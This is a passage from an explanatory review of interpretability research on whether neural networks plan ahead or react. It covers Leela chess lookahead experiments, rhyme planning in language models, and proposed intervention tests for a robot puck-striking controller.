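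They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough, and those that the main network failed, which left about 22,500. The results therefore concern positions where lookahead is unusually useful, and they don't show how often the network relies on it. The selection also left a higher share of sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47 percent of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent.

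For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied one square's activations in one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. In layer 10, doing this at the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest reduction among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 percent only to 37 percent.

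One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square to the square of the immediate move, such as from h4 to g6. This link is one of the head's 4,096 connections between squares. Setting it alone to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this connection can't be the whole mechanism.

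Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. A "rook head", for instance, links squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues identified the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move and blocked them from passing on information from the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently goes beyond representing the present board and uses information about what a rook on h4 would attack while the rook is still elsewhere.

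Finally, a probe that received the square of the immediate move identified the follow-up square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network. This is much weaker evidence than the interventions. The baseline is easy to beat because an untrained network has learned nothing about chess. The weaker Leela network would have been a more demanding baseline, showing how often the follow-up can be guessed with some knowledge of chess. The probe also yields only an on-policy prediction, since the main network solves every puzzle in the set.

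### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the follow-up is the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low but still higher than with an untrained network.

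The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Swapping the activations at the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved somewhere else. It had almost no effect when the player's fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangement of moves whether it came early or late in the line, and the head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz takes this as a sign of general mechanisms that aren't tied to a particular move number, but acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

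Probes could decode the opponent's moves, but swapping activations on the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved there. This seems odd for a network that simulates the game, because the value of an attack depends on the best defence. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be obvious. They also point out that hiding the best defence from the network would not make the attack look worse.

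To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 percent, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would therefore give the same result.

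In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler components called features. They identified the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7 percent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, and it may compare them only when it computes the final probabilities.

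In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave another move, a pawn capture, 35.8 percent. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that seems irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 percent. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. A search that looked just one move ahead would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

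### Could it be pattern recognition?

In the online discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a critic argued that methods like those of Jenner and colleagues can't distinguish the two, even in principle. Suppose the network has learned a pattern in which a knight can reach g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook can then reach h4 and attack the king. To recognise this pattern, the network has to check whether the rook can reach h4, so the activations at h4 will affect its choice, information will pass from h4 to g6, and a probe could read off the rook's move. The critic thinks the important question is "how it got there", not whether the information is present.

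The critic expects search to generalise better than reliance on patterns. A search procedure can find a combination it has never encountered, while a network that relies on patterns needs many examples of each one. The critic argues that the network would be unable to find a tactic that never appeared in its training games.

Nobody has retrained Leela without a tactic, but the critic tried an easier test. The network chooses a move and also estimates the probability of winning. If it chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has foreseen the checkmate, that estimate should be high. The critic used 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games and have only one winning move. The network found this move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its average estimate of White's winning chances in those was only about 40 percent, compared with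 30 percent in the problems it failed. It was more successful with long checkmates than with short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates. Its estimate also fell to almost zero when White had far fewer pieces than Black, even though White had a forced win.

One of the study's authors replied that the puzzles may be so hard that the network often finds the first move by luck, because the move looks natural. The team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weaker network solved. This is a reasonable explanation for the low winning estimates. But the author also thought that lookahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The critic conceded that the results would fit a mixture of lookahead and stored patterns, which narrows the disagreement.

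Pattern recognition explains most of the observations, including the missed checkmate in one move and the strong dependence on the type of puzzle. It doesn't explain as well why so few components have such large effects. If the network had stored thousands of separate patterns, one might expect their effects to be spread over many heads. Instead, one head stands out across thousands of different puzzles and works on later moves too. The rook heads also seem to apply general knowledge about rooks to a square that the rook hasn't reached.

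The critic could reply that patterns share parts, but if those parts are general and the network can combine them in new ways, recognising a three-move pattern is hardly different from looking three moves ahead. Such lookahead would still not be search. In the Sokoban network, researchers watched bad routes form and then disappear because they led nowhere, but nobody has yet shown Leela discarding a line of play in this way.

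### Storing the results of a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a network to reproduce the results of search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the system predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest chance.

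The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network learned to generalise from the results of search done in advance. Yu and colleagues similarly describe their friction-dependent robot policy as precomputation.

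The imitation isn't perfect. Stockfish itself solved 99.8 percent of the puzzles, and the system had trouble finishing games in positions that were already won. When several moves led to a forced checkmate, they all got the highest possible estimate. The system then sometimes switched between different ways of winning without completing any of them, which a player that kept a plan from one move to the next would not do. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among the moves in these positions.

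A transformer that plays strong chess without an explicit search could still be searching internally, with each layer carrying out one step of a longer calculation. In tests with smaller networks of equal size, those with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent of puzzles, compared with 54.7 percent for those with two. Increasing the number of layers to 32 brought no further improvement. Depth evidently helps, but the benefit could come from search or from slow recognition, as with the Sokoban network's extra time. Jenner and colleagues think the larger network may also have learned to look ahead, since it resembles Leela's in design and strength.

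### Solutions that the network drops

A network can also represent the right future and then choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but ended up choosing another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

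When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the lookahead experiments on these puzzles, the results were similar. The follow-up square was still unusually important, and probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. So the network's representation of the follow-up move made the correct move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

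The training objective doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions, it devoted 93 percent of its effort to the correct move. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network itself rated the player's chance of winning higher in the position after the correct move than in the position after the move it chose. Trying both moves and comparing these estimates would therefore have corrected nearly all of the errors.

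Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the correct moves involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

This shows that caution contributes to the errors, but it is weaker evidence that the network had worked out the solution and then played something else. In a broader set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve 34 percent of those it had not solved at any layer. Aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues also rely on the lookahead experiments to argue that the network had computed the solution. Someone who thinks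 these experiments detect patterns would say that one learned pattern had outweighed another. On either view, the decoded follow-up doesn't determine what the network plays.

### Words that a language model has not yet written

Language models raise the same question, since they write one word or part of a word at a time but can produce text that seems to need planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that, as in the patrol robot example, decoding a future word is not evidence of planning. They say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular word later (*forward planning*) and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word (*backward planning*).

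A simple test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. The largest model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing features of this kind made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening the features made "an" much more likely. This is good evidence that the largest model plans, but only about one word ahead.

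Longer plans were rarer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and replaced the features for its rhyme with those for a different sound. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so the features controlled the last word. But the words before it were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words. The models seemed to look up the rhyme only towards the end of the second line. The researchers therefore found forward planning in the couplets but little backward planning.

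*Where's the Plan?* compares what probes can decode with what the models use, in 14 models from three families. At the line break, before a model has written any of the second line, probes could predict the rhyming word, and they generally did so better in larger models. The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line. These are the shares of completions that switched to the new rhyme in the largest model of each family, with every layer replaced:

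| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only the Gemma model relied on it. Five of its attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and they account for most of the effect. The other two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word itself.

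If a model can fail to use a decodable future word, a robot can certainly do the same with a decodable friction coefficient. The couplets also show that testing only the place where a probe succeeds can mislead. Someone who had replaced the activations only at the line break might have concluded that the Llama model ignores the rhyme, when it uses another copy. A recurrent policy can't go back to earlier sensor readings as a transformer can to an earlier word, so whatever it still uses from a test push must be in its memory. But the memory may hold the friction in several forms, and changing only the one that a probe reads may have no effect.

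## Tests that would separate the two in a physical control task

Suppose engineers train a recurrent controller on the puck task by model-free reinforcement learning, and a probe decodes a friction of 0.20 from its memory after the test push. Neither this reading nor the controller's launch of the puck at 1.98 m/s shows whether the controller plans. To find out, researchers would have to look for predictions inside the network, change them and observe how the launch changes.

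Seven tests could help. The speeds come from the stopping-distance formula, and the last column shows how far researchers have got with robots:

| Test | If the controller is reactive | If it plans | Done on robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the results of pushes it doesn't make | The probe finds only what it could calculate from the inputs | The probe finds more than that | Yes, in policies built to predict |
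| Change the stored friction from 0.2 to 0.4 | The launch speed rises to 2.80 m/s, with no predictions involved | Predicted distances halve, then the speed rises to 2.80 m/s | Only the effect on the action |
| Make the same change but hold the predictions fixed | The speed still rises to 2.80 m/s | The speed stays near 1.98 m/s | No |
| Make every predicted distance 20 cm shorter | The speed stays at 1.98 m/s | The speed rises to 2.17 m/s | Yes, with cruder edits |
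| Block the straight path | It launches straight ahead at 1.98 m/s | It bounces the puck off a cushion at 2.21 m/s | Only other changes of goal |
| Allow more computation before the launch | Little gain, or a similar gain on all tables | More gain on tables with more to work out | Yes |
| Trace the weights | Friction leads directly to a speed | A repeated step moves a predicted puck forward | No, only in Sokoban |

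### Decoding pushes that the robot doesn't make

A planner needs predictions for pushes that it rejects, such as a launch at 1.5 m/s that would fall short. A researcher could try to decode these predictions from the controller's activations just before the launch. But on a uniform table, success would be very weak evidence that the controller had made them, because the probe could calculate the stopping distance itself from the stored friction and the launch speed.

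Tables with two surfaces are more informative. Suppose one table has a friction of 0.2 for the first half metre and 0.4 after that, and another has the same surfaces in the opposite order. The average over the metre is 0.3 on both, so stopping at one metre requires a launch at 2.42 m/s on either table. But a launch at 1.98 m/s would stop after 0.75 metres on the first table and after 0.50 metres on the second. A reactive controller trained on such tables needs only the average, so it need not preserve this difference in the layers just before the action, whereas a planner that considers the slower push has to represent the difference.

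The controller's inputs also reveal the order of the surfaces, so the probe has to predict that order better from the activations than from the inputs. The test can miss a planner that considers only pushes close to 2.42 m/s.

The researcher also has to choose launch speeds at random, because the controller's own launches nearly all send the puck about one metre. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model fitted to observed actions predicts the effects of chosen actions only if the data cover enough of those actions and support a causal interpretation. Zhou and colleagues collected suitable data to train the predictor for their striking robot by putting environments with different physical parameters in the same state and executing the same action in each.

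The closest precedent involves *world action models*, robot policies that predict both what the cameras will see and what the robot should do. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulation and ran several alternative movements from it. They made these by shifting the policy's own movement about 2 to 10 centimetres in various directions. A linear probe then ranked the alternatives using the future the policy had predicted for each.

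A probe like this could be detecting the action instead of its consequence. Gao and colleagues could test for this because one of the policies stores actions and predicted scenes separately. The rank correlation with the true results was 0.23 for the predicted scenes and 0.15 for the actions. After the researchers removed what the action probe could explain, the predicted scenes still had a correlation of 0.11, whereas the actions had only 0.02 once the scene probe's contribution was removed. This is good evidence of action-conditioned prediction, though engineers had trained this policy to predict.

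The same policy hardly used this information. Its own estimates of how well each alternative would turn out correlated at only 0.01 with the results. Gao and colleagues built a separate selector that used the predictions, and success rose from 76.9 to 81.6 percent. But in one comparison, a selector given only the present scene and the direction of the shift did almost as well.

### Changing the friction and the predictions

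Suppose a researcher finds activations that seem to encode predicted stopping distances, then overwrites the stored friction coefficient of 0.20 with 0.40. If the controller plans, the predicted distance for a launch at 1.98 m/s should fall from 1.00 to 0.50 metres. This drop should occur earlier in the network's computation than the change in launch speed.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) shows how researchers might find which layers to examine. It copied activations between runs of three robot policies and found that the part that generates actions reads the target's location from a band of only one to three layers. If the puck controller has a similar band, any prediction that guides the launch has to appear by the end of that band. The study could make clean comparisons only at the start of a task, when the robot was in the same position in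 both runs. The puck task also allows a clean comparison after the robot has put the puck back, because everything then looks the same on every table.

*Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the friction estimate in a version of the puck task. The researchers trained a robot arm to poke a puck, estimate its physical properties and then strike it towards a target out of reach. In simulation, they gave the striking policy wrong values for one property at a time. Success fell sharply with errors in the sliding friction or the sideways position of the centre of mass, but less with errors in the static friction. This shows that the policy uses these values, but not whether the policy predicts anything.

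The order of the changes can also mislead, because if the probe calculates distances from the stored friction, its output changes as soon as the friction does. A controller might also make real predictions that don't influence its actions. *BeyondEgo* (2026) describes a robot policy trained with a module that predicts future camera features. Deleting the module after training left every action bit-for-bit identical.

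A researcher can test for this influence by holding the predictions fixed. The researcher records the activations that carry the predictions in a normal run, then overwrites the friction in a second run and pastes the recorded activations into that run. A reactive controller should still launch at 2.80 m/s. A planner should stay close to 1.98 m/s, because it compares the same stopping distances as before. If the controller being tested launches at 2.06 m/s, then about 90 percent of the effect of friction passes through the predictions.

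This test depends heavily on finding the right activations. A reactive network has to pass information about friction through several layers before it sets a speed, and a researcher using a probe may mistake one of these intermediate signals for a predicted distance. Freezing that signal would also remove friction's effect on the speed, so the network would look like a planner. The researcher therefore needs activations that distinguish the results of different pushes on the same table. The test can also miss a planner that stores a second copy of its predictions, as some language models do with a planned rhyme, because freezing one copy may leave the effect in place.

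Changing the predictions alone gives the most specific results. The researcher should shorten all the predicted distances by 20 centimetres and leave the friction unchanged. Changing only one prediction isn't enough, because the planner can replace that push with another at almost the same speed. When all the predictions are shortened, a planner chooses the push that actually moves the object 1.20 metres, with a launch speed of 2.17 m/s, because its altered prediction for that push is exactly one metre.

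A controller could also predict a typical good result first, then produce the action that usually goes with it. *On the Capability Separation* distinguishes this method from comparing actions by their consequences. If such a controller predicts that the puck will stop at 0.80 metres instead of one, it launches the puck more slowly, at 1.77 m/s. The direction of the change distinguishes a planner from a controller that treats its prediction as a target.

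### What edits to robot policies have found so far

Most recent interventions on robot policies have been too crude to measure the direction of the resulting change in behavior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a predictor to an existing policy. The predictor produces a compact description of the scene ten steps ahead, based partly on the policy's initial proposed action, and the policy uses this description to refine that action. The policy succeeded in 93.9 percent of 2,402 simulated attempts at tasks. Its success rate fell to 90.3 percent when the researchers replaced the prediction with random numbers, and to 92.3 percent when they used a prediction from a different attempt.

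The policy therefore uses the content of its predictions, but a wrong prediction seldom makes an attempt fail. Chen and colleagues also trained a version whose predictions could not affect its actions. Over a larger set of 10,030 attempts, it succeeded 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for the full version. A policy can evidently come to depend on its predictions even when another policy performs just as well without using them.

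Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, edited the futures generated by two policies. Mixing noise into the content of these futures changed the policies' actions by less than 1 percent. Swapping the order of two predicted moments changed the actions by 2.3 to 2.4 percent in familiar conditions and by 12.8 to 14.4 percent in unfamiliar ones. A planner's actions should depend on the content, since planning requires predicting whether the puck reaches the target. But the noise was mild, so the policies may still have been able to use much of the original prediction.

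*Z-sight* (2026) replaced its policy's predictions with features of the actual future scene instead of noise. This reduced the error between the policy's actions and those of human demonstrators by 11.9 percent. The improvement is consistent with an agent that acts on its predictions, but the policy could also have inferred the action from its outcome without evaluating anything, because the actual future scene shows what the demonstrator did.

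Two other findings show why the direction matters. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a policy's activations with those from a run with a different instruction, and found that the actions can change without moving towards the new goal. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot that correctly predicted that its action would leave its blocks in the wrong order, then carried out the action, apparently without using the prediction to reject it.

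### Blocking the path

Suppose a cushion runs parallel to the puck's straight path, 37.5 centimetres to one side, and an engineer puts a forbidden zone in the middle of that path. The puck can still reach the target by bouncing off the cushion halfway along. This route is 1.25 metres long, so the robot has to launch the puck at 2.21 m/s, assuming the puck loses no speed in the bounce. The physics hasn't changed, so a planner can use the model it already has, while a table of launch speeds for straight pushes is no help.

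The agent in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) should pass this test because it simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps, discards those that break a safety rule at any point, and picks the best of the rest. If none remain, it declines to act.

A learned controller needs an input that represents the forbidden zone, and it must learn what that input means during training. Training on many zones and cushions can also teach a reactive controller to bounce the puck, so the best test zones differ in shape or position from those in training. Failure does not rule out planning, because a planner may have learned to evaluate only the distance from the target.

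Tests that change the goal also need a comparison with chance. In *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues restarted robots from the same position with instructions to pick different objects. Ten policies followed every instruction from only 3.9 percent of 1,000 starting positions, compared with the 16 percent expected from an agent that ignores the instructions. They scored below chance because they tended to choose the same object every time. An agent based on GPT-6 succeeded from 88 percent, so the tasks were possible.

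### More computation, and a look at the weights

Once the robot has put the puck back, researchers can give the network more time to compute by repeating the same sensor readings. Because the puck isn't moving, the controller gets no new evidence to improve its friction estimate. A planner should gain more from the extra computation on a table with several cushions and obstacles than on an empty one. On a uniform table it may gain nothing, since the launch speed follows from a simple formula.

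*Recurrent-Depth VLA* (Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot policy that can repeat part of its computation any number of times. Some tasks that it always failed with one repetition succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with four, while success on simpler tasks levelled off quickly. A planner would produce this pattern, but so might a policy that needs several repetitions to finish producing any action. This policy may be such a case, because it starts each decision from random numbers and was trained with about 32 repetitions on average. In one example, it used about 14 repetitions for grasping and 7 to 9 for simpler movements, but this difference could reflect the need for precision rather than foresight.

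The weights could show what the extra computation does. A simulator of the puck might repeat two updates,

x ← x + vΔt and v ← v − μgΔt,

where x is the puck's position and Δt is a short interval. With a friction of 0.2 and intervals of a tenth of a second, the predicted puck loses about 0.2 m/s each time and stops after about ten updates. Finding weights that do this, and showing that the launch speed depends on the result, would be strong evidence of planning. In Sokoban, researchers have traced a comparable step that extends a route by one square.

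A network could plan without such a loop by calculating the stopping distance of each candidate push directly from v²/(2μg). Finding the loop would also not be enough to show planning, because a reactive controller could use the same updates to track a puck outside its camera's view.

### Trying the tests on agents whose workings are known

Researchers should first check that these tests give the right answers on agents whose workings are known. Otherwise, a negative result on an unfamiliar controller could mean either that the controller is reactive or that the test doesn't work.

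*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, with DRC and the supposed non-planner IMPALA on Sokoban. A prediction of an agent's next five actions counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40 to 87 percent when the predictor received the sequence of moves that the agent's search had explored most. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the agent's activations improved accuracy only moderately.

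Bush and colleagues later traced plans inside another copy of DRC. The earlier comparison would therefore have failed to distinguish a learned planner from an agent that supposedly doesn't plan, although the earlier copy had only a tenth as much training and may not have planned as well. The gap between MuZero and DRC may also be partly due to format, because MuZero's plan is an explicit list of moves and DRC's is a pattern of activations. It is also uncertain whether IMPALA plans. Chung, Niekum and Krueger classified it as a non-planner because of its training algorithm and its poor record on planning tasks, but Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in another network without memory.

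Chung, Niekum and Krueger also tried to predict whether an agent would step on a randomly chosen square that had no effect on its reward, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help. Likewise, a puck controller that plans may represent how far the puck will stop from the target but not which way up it will land. The researchers also predicted DRC's and IMPALA's actions very accurately by running the agents in a separate model of the game, so an outsider can forecast an agent's behaviour without finding any forecast inside the agent.

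For the puck task, the negative control should be a reactive policy that receives the friction as an input. The striking policy of Aoyama and colleagues is a natural candidate. In simulation, their robot hit the target in 90.1 percent of attempts, while the other methods they tried hit it in at most 40 percent. With real pucks, the friction estimates settled at 0.09 for a puck on ball bearings, 0.12 for nylon and 0.15 for aluminium, and eight of nine strikes succeeded. But they trained the striking policy by model-free reinforcement learning, so it might conceivably have learned to look ahead. A very small network fitted directly to the formula for launch speed would be safer.

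The **positive control** should learn a model of the puck, predict the results of many launch speeds and choose the best speed. Zhang and colleagues built a simple example, a StarCraft II agent that simulates a proposed action before keeping or revising it. Researchers can directly read and edit such an agent's predictions, so it may be much easier to test than a network that learned to plan by itself. They could make the comparison fairer by training a single network to reproduce the whole procedure, with its final choice depending only on its predicted distances.

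Researchers could check whether the protocol can tell prediction from planning by running it on agents that predict but do not plan. The agent built by Byrd and colleagues uses its learned transition model to train its policy, not to compare actions when it acts. One of its tasks is to throw a ball of unknown mass into a goal. A researcher could run the agent's model to get predictions for many throws, but editing those predictions should not change the throw. The predictor in *BeyondEgo* should give the same result. An experiment that classified either agent as a planner would be flawed.

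### Why this is harder than a board game

Researchers can't probe a puck controller square by square, as they did with the Sokoban network. A plan in its memory might take the form of a path, a stopping distance or an error relative to the target, so a probe may fail because researchers looked for the wrong form, even if the controller has a plan.

Edits are also harder to control. In Sokoban, an edit can turn one arrow into another, whereas a push varies continuously. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) suppressed internal features of robot policies by different amounts and found that success changed abruptly over a narrow range. An edit that was slightly too strong could make the arm unstable. Because a broken controller will also launch the puck at a different speed, researchers should check that small edits produce small changes of the size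 the formula predicts.

Many robots have little use for long plans, because they can correct their mistakes within a fraction of a second. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a policy on more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. One version learned to predict video during training but skipped the predictions when acting. It succeeded 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 and 91.3 percent for two versions that predicted future video before acting. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8 percent. Learning to predict video evidently gave the policy better representations, which it could use without predicting the future when it acted.

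Whether foresight helps depends on the task. *Utility-WAM* (2026) found that predicted futures helped with long tasks, made little difference to standard ones and caused severe failures in tasks that needed precision. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a horizon of only ten steps, the link from prediction to action helped with spatial tasks but lowered success on long tasks from 83.2 to 80.2 percent. If researchers test for planning on tasks where it brings no benefit, they may find none in a controller that plans on other tasks.

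Feedback also makes it harder to tell what an action leads to. If a wheeled robot brakes now, where it ends up depends on everything it does afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried 16 very similar movements from each saved state and found that 98 percent of the differences in success between them came from later chance events. They had to repeat each movement several times to measure its effect. With a physical robot, researchers can't restore the starting state exactly.

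Some controllers fall between reacting and planning. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s and its commands take effect after a tenth of a second. The robot travels 20 centimetres in that time, so a good controller predicts where it will be and chooses a command for that position. The robot studied by Janny and colleagues may have learned something similar. Changing this prediction would change the action, just as in a planner, but the controller predicts the result of commands it has already sent and doesn't compare possible new ones. Researchers can tell the difference by checking whether the prediction varies with the command under consideration.

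The puck task avoids several of these problems because the robot gets one launch and can't influence the puck afterwards. But on a uniform table the right speed is the square root of a simple product, so a controller has little need to plan. Cushions and obstacles would make planning more useful. To favour planning over memorised responses, engineers would have to train the controller on too many arrangements for it to learn a separate response to each, and hold back some kinds of arrangement for the tests.
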